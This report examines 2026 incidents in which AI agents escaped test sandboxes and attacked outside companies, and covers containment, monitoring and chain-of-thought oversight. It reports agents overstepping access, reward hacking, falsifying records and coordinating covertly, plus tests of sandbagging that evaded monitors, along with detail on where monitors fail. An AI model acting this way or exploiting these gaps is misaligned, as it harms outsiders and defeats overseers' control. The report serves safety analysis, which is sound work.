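OpenAI attributes its incident largely to reward hacking, and its records show that training had rewarded some of the behaviour that later caused the incident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by studying its outputs. It instead found a way to copy the program, submitted the copy and received the reward. OpenAI reviewed the training runs that contributed to the incident and found that cheating had become more common. In one run that contributed to the main model, attempts to probe infrastructure also increased, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between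 agents.

Reward hacking fits the Claude incidents less well. Claude was trying to win the exercise by attacking what it treated as targets, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. Biased reasoning also did not become more common during the training runs Anthropic examined. The company could not identify a root cause.

Tasks with no apparent solution appear in nearly all the well-documented cases. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about

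(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them work.

No model has solved 22% of ExploitGym's tasks, and some of these may just be very hard. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw, which is more than the share left unsolved. Either the estimate is too high, or models have been passing some impossible tasks by unintended means.

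The same pressure appears in other cases. Opus 4.7 turned to the real company after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. The internal Claude model's target had disappeared. In several of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that it matters a great deal whether a model has an acceptable way to stop. Researchers gave the internal model a command for ending a task if its environment had failed, and told it that it would not be penalized for using the command for a valid reason. In replays from the point where the target disappeared, the model gave up within four steps every time. Raftari recommends that tasks offer such an exit. Similarly, the critic thezvi, in *What Happened*, lists OpenAI's failure to reward agents for reporting broken tasks among the company's early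 mistakes.

The exit was less effective later on. After the model had started debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten steps in only 40% of replays. Some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly. Removing impossible tasks from tests would prevent some incidents, but customers will also give agents impossible tasks, and agents must be able to fail at those without attacking anyone.

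### Operational failure or misalignment?

A model is misaligned when it acts against what its developers or users want because of its own tendencies, not just because of misuse or a failure in a system around it. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September it had concluded that they did show misalignment, in the form of biased reasoning and recklessness, but it did not consider this a new kind of misalignment. In each incident, a single model had pursued its assigned task, with no sign of other goals or coordination with other agents.

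OpenAI accepts that its agents were misaligned but describes the incident as "an outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long working times and messages from other agents. Its best evidence comes from later, preliminary experiments, in which the instructions and harness that its customers use could cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

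The word "outlier" is still hard to accept. The first attempt to break out occurred during a spreadsheet task in May, not a hacking test, and similar behaviour increased during training. On July 19, agents using a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and took control of a group of OpenAI's research servers. The outside review cannot settle whether the behaviour was an outlier, because OpenAI had excluded from its scope how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

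AISI concludes that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour but do not fully explain it. i24NEWS's *Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Google's Heather Adkins also pointed to the models, saying that the incidents showed the importance of training them to behave responsibly. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the account by Hugging Face, one of the victims, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is good evidence against malice, but a model can be misaligned without being malicious.

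Both explanations can be true. Proper isolation would have prevented the incidents at Irregular, and a better-behaved model would have left the real companies alone even with the connection open. If the test environment was the only problem, a developer can fix it and release the same model, but a model that tends to overstep may do so again on a customer's computer, where internet access is normal. The AISI incident is the best evidence of such a tendency because the agents misused legitimate access, although their classifiers were off and their task was to attack.

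In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right about the simulation, so it is unclear what they would do on a real network.

METR has agreed to investigate the Claude incidents independently. It will have access to transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred and to employees who may share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, that Anthropic was giving METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees. Such access could let METR look for a wider pattern of misbehaviour, which was not allowed in the review at OpenAI.

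## How can a model be contained while it is trained, tested and used inside the company?

A test for a dangerous capability must be realistic enough to reveal it, yet contained enough to be safe if the model has it. These aims conflict because a model without tools, data or other machines to work on may fail at something it could do with them. They conflict more when staff use a model for their own work, since they want it to access the company's real systems.

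*AI Sandboxes* (2026), which classifies test environments, requires a sandbox to have monitoring, a means of intervening and a way to keep evidence, as well as isolation. In most of the 2026 incidents, nobody was in a position to notice or intervene.

### Preparing and running a contained test

Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, argues that a test environment is part of the security boundary and sets out what a team should do before, during and after a run. The seven steps below, in rough order, combine these proposals with the controls OpenAI adopted after its own incident.

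The team starts by listing the systems the agent may touch. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no such list, attacked a real company that shared its target's name. A list of network addresses is less ambiguous than a name. Internet standards reserve some domain names for testing, so a fictional company never needs a domain that someone else could own. The list should be enforced by the network controls as well as stated in the instructions, because an instruction alone works only if the model follows it. Listing the permitted systems makes the test somewhat less realistic, since real attackers have to find their targets. Permitting a whole range of simulated addresses, most of them unimportant, means the agent still has to do much of that searching.

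Next, the team removes any passwords, access keys and shared services that the task doesn't need. Siddik recommends tying each credential to the permitted targets, so that a key an agent finds in the sandbox doesn't work outside it. Shared services are harder to remove because agents need software packages. OpenAI's sandboxes got theirs through an internal service, which agents then used to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company has since removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when unused.

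A team can avoid a shared package service by copying a fixed set of packages into each sandbox before the run. But an agent may then fail because it needs a package that wasn't included, and the result will understate its ability. Siddik considers it an open question whether a team can secure a live package service without disrupting the installations that depend on it.

The team then gives each training or testing job its own isolated environment. This stops an agent that breaks into something from reaching other jobs, and makes it harder for agents to work together as OpenAI's did. The programs around the agent need isolating too. A scoring program, for instance, has to open the agent's files, and a malicious file could take it over. OpenAI therefore requires stronger sandboxes both for code a model writes and for software that its output could compromise. Separate environments use more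 computing power and take longer to set up. They also prevent the team from testing how agents cooperate, unless it puts a group in one sandbox.

Since any sandbox can fail, the team needs a second boundary that does not depend on the first. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this nested containment. The agents, their tools and their data sit inside a sandbox whose controls the testers may relax, and an independently enforced outer boundary protects everything else. The outer boundary is essential when a test measures whether an agent can escape the inner sandbox. OpenAI now designs its networks so that breaking into one workload or supporting service does not, by itself, give access to the internet or to other internal networks.

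A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the boundaries being independent. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of breaking through each of two boundaries. If they have nothing in common, its chance of getting through both is 1%. Now suppose both rely on the same login service, and the agent has a 5% chance of taking that over and opening both at once. Its chance of escape becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%

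A third boundary that relied on the same service would lower this only to about 5.1%, whereas removing the service would bring it back to 1%. Keeping the boundaries independent is expensive because the company has to build and maintain two sets of controls, ideally with different software and administrators.

Before the run, the team checks every outside connection by trying to send a message from inside the sandbox to its own machine on the internet. This check would probably have caught the misconfiguration at Irregular. It is quick and doesn't make the test less realistic, so it is probably the most worthwhile of the seven measures. But a check is valid only for the configuration the team tested, and developers run a huge number of tests. If each run had a one-in-a-million chance of a containment failure, the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review would have had a 13% chance of at least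 one. Software therefore has to repeat the check before every run and block the run if any message gets out.

Someone must also have the authority and the means to stop the run. In June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run, and they let it continue. Siddik calls for a stop rule that the person operating the test can apply, and an advance plan for pausing the run, preserving the evidence and notifying anyone affected. When an outside company hosts the test, the plan has to divide these duties between the host and the developer. Occasionally, a false alarm will ruin a run. The loss is trivial for an attempt at Zero Energy, which cost a few hundred dollars, but it may be large for a training run that takes weeks, which gives staff a reason to hesitate before stopping one.

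Afterwards, the team compares the records with the list of permitted systems. This review comes too late to prevent a first break-in, but it can prevent another. Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for up to seven months, until the company searched its old transcripts. Network logs are a better place to start than transcripts because they show which addresses an agent contacted, regardless of what the agent believed about them, and software can flag any address that is not on the list. Transcripts can then help explain why the agent contacted it. The team has to keep both kinds of record where the agent cannot alter them, because some of OpenAI's agents worked out how to falsify their records.

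Siddik does not claim that any one control would have prevented the incidents, and notes that the strongest evidence for sandboxes and restricted privileges comes from limited experimental settings. A team short of time would still do well to start with the connection check and the address list, because they take little effort and directly address the failures at Irregular.

### Full isolation or limited internet access

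By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved toward full isolation. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (Reuters, via KSL) reports that OpenAI barred internet access while training its most advanced models. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, and that Anthropic had cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

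The alternative is usually a list of permitted websites. An agent can then read documentation and download tools, as a human attacker would. But many ordinary sites also accept input, through a contact form, a comment box or a place to upload code, so an agent allowed to read a site may also be able to use it to affect strangers. Some of AISI's agents did affect strangers after the institute connected them to the internet for realism.

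Isolation can also make a test underestimate what a model can do, and the developer may then release it with too few safeguards. For example, an isolated agent cannot research a company's staff or persuade a stranger to help. *AI Sandboxes* notes that a cyber range supports experiments with attacks but cannot show how a system will behave in the field without evidence that the results carry over.

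Success in isolation is strong evidence of a capability, but failure may only mean that the model lacked something it would have had outside. Both Astra models took over Zero Energy without internet access, so AISI did not have to connect them to learn that they were dangerous. A team can therefore test in isolation first and consider connecting only the models that fail. It would then not need to connect the models most able to do damage online.

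That order reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The Claude models that reached real systems did so by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords, so a model could fail a hard test in isolation and still harm someone on the open internet. A model might also fail the test on purpose. Where isolated tests aren't enough, a team could give the agent a saved copy of part of the web and simulated people to write to. This takes work to build and is less realistic than the open internet, but nobody is harmed if a simulated maintainer approves malicious code.

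### Why outside evaluators need the same standard

An outside evaluator often receives a model with its classifiers switched off. The model is just as capable on the evaluator's servers as on the developer's, but the developer's containment does not cover it there. Developers that use the same evaluator are also all exposed to that evaluator's mistakes, as those using Irregular were.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk tests. A developer could go further and withhold the unrestricted model until the testers have passed the same connection checks and agreed to the same stop rule.

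A strict containment standard could exclude small evaluators. Even AISI, which has government backing, needed five months to prepare Zero Energy. If only a few organisations can meet it, developers will have fewer independent evaluators to choose from. Developers could instead let evaluators work inside the developers' own secure environment, but the evaluators would then have less control over test conditions.

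Outsiders can also examine the developer's containment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that assessors could review how a company decides which agents need a sandbox, whether staff follow those rules and whether the company would detect an escape. Developers may be reluctant to allow this, even when the assessors work on site, because details of sandboxes and network limits would be valuable to an attacker. This concern is reasonable, but a company that admits no outside assessors has to find every flaw itself. METR and Redwood Research reported in October, according to KSL, that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

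### OpenAI's pauses and its terms for resuming

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon provided a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could restart.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. On August 18, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training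 for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety.

OpenAI set these terms for resuming work:

- Workloads involving Astra or specialised cybersecurity models, and all other cyber-related workloads, must meet the strictest level of security.
- All reinforcement learning and testing with tools requires monitoring if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers any use with tools.
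- Safety and alignment research moves to the new environments first.
- The largest planned reinforcement learning run stays on hold while smaller runs provide more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

OpenAI reports that the pause was very expensive and delayed its research, and a significant number of workloads were still waiting when it published the terms. Engineers can verify most of the terms because they concern the environment or the monitoring. The condition for the largest run is much less precise, because OpenAI did not specify how much evidence of alignment would be enough.

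In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats that as a long-term aim and acknowledges that AI models are harder to analyse this rigorously than systems in those industries, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

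The improved containment soon failed when an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration in September and briefly gained limited internet access. In response, OpenAI again halted training and testing of its most capable models. KSL reports that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on October 1 with additional safeguards. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new approach as an "offline world" with several layers of isolation. When the company had its strongest models attack it, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers) and found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

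It is good that OpenAI's own agents found these flaws first, but a list of flaws does not show how many remain. Comparing two independent searches can give a rough estimate. Suppose OpenAI's agents found 20 flaws and outside reviewers found 10, of which 5 were already on the agents' list. The agents would have caught half of the flaws the reviewers found, which suggests that they caught about half of all the flaws. The total would then be about 40, with 15 still undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, because both searches tend to find the flaws that are easy to spot. OpenAI could publish such an estimate without describing any of the flaws.

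Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that it did not need a similar pause because its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require one. Anthropic had disclosed its first three incidents less than three weeks earlier. Those occurred in tests at an outside company, so they did not show that Anthropic's training was unsafe, but they did weaken its claim about its guardrails. The form submissions and bypassed restrictions it disclosed in October weaken that claim further.

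### Protecting the weights

Containment also has to prevent theft of the model, since a thief could run a copy of the weights without its maker's safeguards. OpenAI's 2024 *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes protecting weights as a central purpose of the company's research security. In August 2026, OpenAI added stronger protections and encryption for its more capable models.

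Encryption makes the contents of a stolen disk unreadable. But a server usually has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder on that server may still be able to copy them. The company therefore still needs to limit who can log in to those machines and what the machines can send out.

The larger a model's weights are, the longer they take to steal. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte per second. If the network capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, the same copy would take more than 11 days, which would give the security team far longer to notice. The cap would also slow researchers who need to move large files, so the company would have to allow exceptions for approved transfers and guard the approval process as carefully as the weights.

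An agent in a research cluster may be running near the stored weights of its own model or a more capable one. The network boundaries that keep agents off the internet also make it harder for them to send weights out. These boundaries provide much less protection against an employee or agent that misuses a model through authorized access.

### AI research agents with access to company systems

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. It is an early paper on the subject from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The internal version of a system may have different safeguards and wider access than the customer version, and the company can use it for its most valuable work, including AI research.

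Companies have a strong incentive to use their models internally for AI research. AI researchers are scarce, and a company that automates their work could use each model to build a better one, widening its lead. Stix and colleagues expect that some companies may keep their best systems for internal use, possibly for as long as they run them. Tests done only before general release would then never take place.

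On control, Stix and colleagues are mainly concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model that worked on training programs or safety research could build up resources and influence later models while avoiding detection. They present this scenario as hypothetical. The incidents of 2026 are only partial evidence for it, because most of the agents were pursuing the tasks they had been given. An agent without hidden goals could still do damage while doing this work. For example, one that cheats to raise its score could write a faulty test, which the company might then use to judge its next model.

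A full sandbox is of limited use here, because a research agent has to read the company's code, run experiments and hand over results that people will use. According to its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI relies on sandboxes during research but emphasises alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment. Containment therefore depends more on the model's behaviour during internal deployment, when it has access to more of the company.

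Stix and colleagues recommend testing a model for scheming before internal use and giving staff different levels of access according to need. They also propose a dedicated team and an oversight board to supervise internal use, and emergency plans drawn up with governments. These measures mostly apply to people, so the company also has to check what its agents can access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests testing whether an agent could obtain computing power that nobody granted it, and comparing its access to tools and data with what its task requires.

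### Apollo's framework applied to one agent

A later Apollo report, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), offers a method for setting such limits. It deliberately concentrates on factors outside the model, because researchers do not yet understand well how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control. The framework has three parts:

- Deployment context is what the system is for and the environment in which it works.
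- Affordances are the resources and opportunities that the environment gives it for affecting the world.
- Permissions are what it has authorization to do with those affordances.

For example, a connection to a code library is an affordance, while permission determines whether the agent may change the code or only read it.

A company might use an agent to make the training program for its next model run faster. The first step is to decide whether the context is high-stakes. Stix and colleagues put AI research in that category, alongside critical national infrastructure and military uses, so this job qualifies even though it sounds like routine engineering. They also ask how a failure could spread. An error in the training program could affect every model trained with it, and then any monitor or test built on those models.

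The next step is to ask whether the task requires each affordance and what else the agent could do with it. The company then grants the narrowest permission that still lets the agent do its work. For this agent, the result might look like this:

| Affordance | What it could enable beyond the task | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | A harmful change to the next model | Read it and propose changes; a person approves each one |
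| Computing cluster | Training runs nobody approved | Small experiments within a fixed budget |
| Weights of the company's best model | Theft, or a copy running without a monitor | None; a small test model instead |
| Monitoring and scoring programs | Weaker checks on this agent or the next model | None |
| Internet | Actions against outsiders | None; staff supply the documentation |
| Staff chat | Persuading someone to widen its access | Post results in one channel |

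Under the framework, the company should also weigh the benefits of less human oversight against the risks. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and proposes three changes to the training program. At ten seconds each, a person would need more than five and a half hours to approve every action, and would soon stop reading them. Reviewing each proposed change for half an hour would take 90 minutes and would cover the point where the agent's work starts to affect the next model.

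Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more affordances or permissions. Someone other than the engineer waiting for the example agent's results should therefore review requests to widen its access. That engineer has an incentive to agree, and may have spent all day reading the agent's explanations of how its limits slow it down.

The hardest instruction to follow is to consider every action that an affordance could enable. OpenAI did not intend its shared internal service to become a message board, and a table like the one above would probably have listed it only as a source of software packages. Having other agents attack the environment can reveal some of these unexpected uses before the research agent starts work.

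Permissions also tend to grow. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems broader access over time, until a malfunction or a misaligned goal could be enough to cause a loss of control. For the example agent, this might begin with a reasonable request for a larger computing budget. A company can limit this growth by giving every permission an expiry date, so that someone has to justify renewing it.

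## What can monitoring catch, and how fast must it act?

Monitoring can catch harmful work whose individual steps look innocent, if the monitor sees the whole session and someone acts on the alert. OpenAI's internal system allows about an hour between spotting a serious problem and pausing the work. That is fast enough to interrupt a long break-in but too slow to prevent a single harmful act, so software also has to check some actions before they run.

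### What a monitor can watch

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can examine much more than the latest message. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists the main sources of information, including the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing text) and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts).

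| What the monitor sees | What this adds |
|---|---|
| One request or reply | Openly harmful content |
| Chain of thought | The purpose of an ambiguous action |
| Tool actions | What the agent actually did |
| Whole session | How the steps fit together |
| Account history | Patterns that build up over weeks |

Checking messages one at a time can miss a harmful sequence because each step may be ordinary, like the three office chores that together make up a theft of files. Suppose 1 session in 100,000 is a theft, and a theft takes eight steps, each three times as common in thefts as in honest work. Seeing one step raises the chance of theft only to about 3 in 100,000. Seeing all eight multiplies the odds by 3⁸, or 6,561, which raises the chance to about 1 in 16. The real gain would be smaller because honest users also tend to do these steps together, but the full sequence is still much stronger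 evidence than any single step.

OpenAI assesses cyber misuse at the level of an operation or campaign, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). When an account passes a set risk level, automated systems and sometimes staff review it more closely. OpenAI can then add monitoring, make the model refuse more, restrict its cyber or biology abilities, or ban the account. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label each request with a code identifying the end user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

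Reviewing weeks of activity requires stored records. The Frontier Model Forum considers such records a cheap way to find what live detection missed, but many users do not want a company to keep their conversations.

### Misuse and unauthorized action

A misuse monitor checks a model's behaviour against the developer's rules about what people may get from the model, while a monitor for unauthorized action has to work out what each user allowed. Deleting a database breaks no rule against misuse, but it is a serious failure if the user asked only for a report.

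In OpenAI's misuse monitor for Astra, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about the safety rules, decides whether to block the reply. For some higher-risk uses, detectors that read Astra's activations can also pause a reply partway through while another check runs. The monitor can therefore often stop harmful content before it reaches the user.

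OpenAI's monitor for unauthorized action reads the chain of thought together with the agent's actions and the conversation. It runs alongside the agent without delaying it. The monitor can pause or end a session, but OpenAI warns that harm may occur before it does so. Coverage also depends on how a customer connects to the model. Some requests have no persistent conversation identifier, so the monitor can check each one but cannot link them into a session or pause that session. Monitoring for those customers therefore has the same problem as checking single messages.

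To compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated each model continuing 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given Codex, its programming tool. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's as actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, or worse. In one of the flagged cases, the user had asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications, and Astra found the service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. A monitor for user misuse would have had little to flag, because the user only wanted to fix a fault.

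### OpenAI's multistage system

The system that OpenAI introduced for its own training, testing and internal use in August 2026 has four steps:

1. Activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power as a case becomes more worrying. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
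3. If the concern remains, the system alerts staff. OpenAI aims to do this within 30 minutes of the monitoring first bringing up the activity. A likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
4. Those teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

The last step may be the most important change, because it makes pausing the default. In June, OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue after seeing that its agents were using a shared service as a message board. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to let it continue.

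The rule still depends on someone answering the alert. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if nobody responds quickly, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies widely by kind of work. At that rate, monitoring a typical $168 attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra to take over Zero Energy would cost about $34. For the version that monitors customers' agents, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions only a "significant compute cost".

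Monitoring in stages reduces the computing power needed. If an investigator uses as much computing power as the model it examines, investigating everything would double the total, and a budget of 20% of the model's computing power would cover at most a fifth of its work. Activation classifiers use very little computing power, so they can check all the work and select which parts to investigate, but any problem they miss will not reach the investigators.

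### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful sessions are rare. Suppose 10 sessions in a million are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of them but flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. It will flag 9.5 harmful sessions on average and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 1 alert in 100 will point to a harmful session.

Now add a second stage that keeps 95% of the real alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones:

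| Per million sessions | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Innocent sessions flagged | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 47% |
| Staff time at 15 minutes per alert | 252 hours | 5 hours |

The second stage misses half a harmful session on average but saves nearly 250 hours of work. It will perform worse in practice if both stages tend to make the same mistakes.

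Staff who see many false alarms learn to expect them. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that form part of a wider misaligned plan, and reports that only false positives and artificial cases made to test the monitor had triggered it. Someone who receives such an alert has good statistical reasons to doubt it, which is why a rule that makes pausing the default is useful.

Monitoring can also fail when an alert about sabotage is given too low a priority. In the simulated Codex tasks, the monitor gave one of the two lowest flags to 13.6% of Astra's continuations, or about 7,400, which is too many to page a security team for each. But in tests where OpenAI told Astra to sabotage simulated company systems during a coding job, the production monitor sometimes failed to assign the top priority, which pages the team. A strict monitor that saw the full record missed almost none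 of the sabotage. If staff don't read a lower-priority alert until the next morning, the result may be much the same as if the monitor had missed the sabotage.

False alarms are a much smaller problem where misbehaviour is common. In AISI's hacking challenge, agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs. The detector in the example would have flagged an average of 9.5 of those runs and 0.1 innocent ones, so nearly 99% of its alerts would have been real. Tests of dangerous abilities are therefore among the easiest places to monitor well. OpenAI's monitoring had a gap there before the Hugging Face incident, because the company had concentrated on training runs and its staff's coding agents.

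### How much an agent can do in an hour

An agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 actions in an hour. If a monitor alerts staff 30 minutes after it first detects something, and staff take another 30 minutes to pause the work, the agent could take all 720 actions in that time. At the same pace, the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would take about 500,000 actions in an hour.

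Whether an hour is fast enough depends on the harm. OpenAI's agents took most of 13 hours to go from one Hugging Face server to wide control, so a pause after an hour would have prevented much of the damage. But the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published was online for only about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it in that time.

Automatic pausing would remove the half hour that staff need, but it would also stop more innocent work. In the example above, pausing every session flagged by the first stage would interrupt 1,000 innocent sessions per million, while waiting for the second stage would interrupt only 10. A mistaken pause usually just delays work, whereas stolen data cannot be recalled, so it makes sense to pause automatically once the investigators have confirmed a concern and let staff decide afterwards whether to resume.

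### A test with hindsight

OpenAI found that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had monitors of this kind in July but was not running them on the tests involved. With a day's warning, even a slow response could have prevented the break-in.

This is encouraging, but a test on a past incident is weaker evidence than a live test. While investigating, OpenAI made its monitoring better at recognising the behaviour involved, so success on the same incident is little evidence that the monitors would catch the next one, which may look different. OpenAI also did not say how many false alarms the monitors would have raised in the same period. That number matters because a monitor that flagged every session would also have caught the agents, but would have been unusable.

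The finding also concerns only the page, not whether staff would have acted on it. Staff did not act on the June alert.

A better test would insert staged incidents into ordinary work without warning the people on call, and would use behaviour that the monitor's designers had not seen. The developer could measure how many incidents the monitor caught, how long staff took to pause the work and how many false alarms they handled meanwhile. Catching 20 out of 20 would be strong evidence that the true detection rate is above 86%, because a monitor with a lower rate would catch all 20 less than one time in 20. By the same standard, catching one out of one would show only that the rate is above 5%.

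### Blocking an action before it runs

Checking an action before it runs avoids the delay. In Codex, a feature called auto-review uses a second model to check any action that needs extra permissions. The second model can block the action or prompt the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments on records from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. This test also used a past incident, but a flag raised before an action runs can prevent it, whereas someone who gets a page has to act quickly to stop an agent that is still running.

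The harness has to enforce the block, since asking an agent to wait for permission is not enough. AISI gave Astra hard hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra often asked for permission before certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In another test, however, OpenAI placed Astra in office tasks just after auto-review had rejected an action, and Astra never tried to get around the rejection.

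Blocking has a price, which grows with the length of the task. Suppose the check wrongly blocks 1 harmless action in 1,000. If it covers all 720 actions in an hour's work, the chance of at least one wrongful interruption is

1 − 0.999⁷²⁰ ≈ 51%

If it covers only the 14 most consequential actions, the chance falls to 1.4%. A two-second check would add 24 minutes to the task in the first case and about half a minute in the second.

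OpenAI warned users before Astra's release that its safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a paused task and continue. A task that other companies' software runs through the API stops instead, which could waste hours of work if it has been running all night.

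Blocking is best suited to actions that affect outsiders or that nobody can undo, such as publishing a file, sending data out of the company, deleting records or expanding the agent's own permissions. Reading a file or running a calculation inside a sandbox can usually wait for later review. A developer that blocks too many actions will also teach its users to approve everything, as Claude Code's users nearly did.

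### When the reasoning becomes less informative

Chain-of-thought monitoring is valuable because actions alone are often ambiguous. A model that answers a test question wrongly may not know the answer, or it may be sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). The answer looks the same either way, but the model's reasoning may reveal the difference. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final answers.

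Developers can make a model's chain of thought less useful for monitoring by training on it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when models were penalised for "bad thoughts", such as a stated plan to cheat, most of the cheating continued but the models stopped revealing their intentions. Developers who use the chain of thought to detect misbehaviour therefore have good reason not to reward or punish its contents.

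Even without such training, the reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because it was shorter and often left out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's, but a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions did worse on Astra overall.

AISI estimated that Astra can solve mathematics problems with a "time horizon" of 30.9 minutes without writing any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A model that can do more without writing leaves less reasoning to monitor. Astra also has more control than Sol over the reasoning it does write. When OpenAI gave the models instructions about the style of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length chains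 of thought and Sol in 16.1%. OpenAI does not know why this control increased, but it is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or punish the reasoning to any significant extent.

OpenAI also told models to sandbag and conceal it, because control over style does not show that a model hides anything. On one set of questions, a monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging if Astra attempted it. This matters especially before release, when developers rely on tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

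These results show what Astra can do when instructed, but not how often it would do so unprompted. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is "very worried" that Astra is already sandbagging on safety tasks it dislikes. AISI found no unprompted sabotage when it had Astra help with simulated safety research. This is evidence against Williams's concern, but it would be stronger if monitors were better at distinguishing deliberate failure from real failure.

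Complex plans remain easier to detect. When OpenAI had Astra secretly work on hard mathematics problems during a programming job, a monitor with access to everything, checking for unrelated mathematics, detected it every time. Astra evidently could not hide long reasoning that it needed to write down. OpenAI's monitors are probably more reliable against a long, improvised attack than against a quiet decision to do a task badly.

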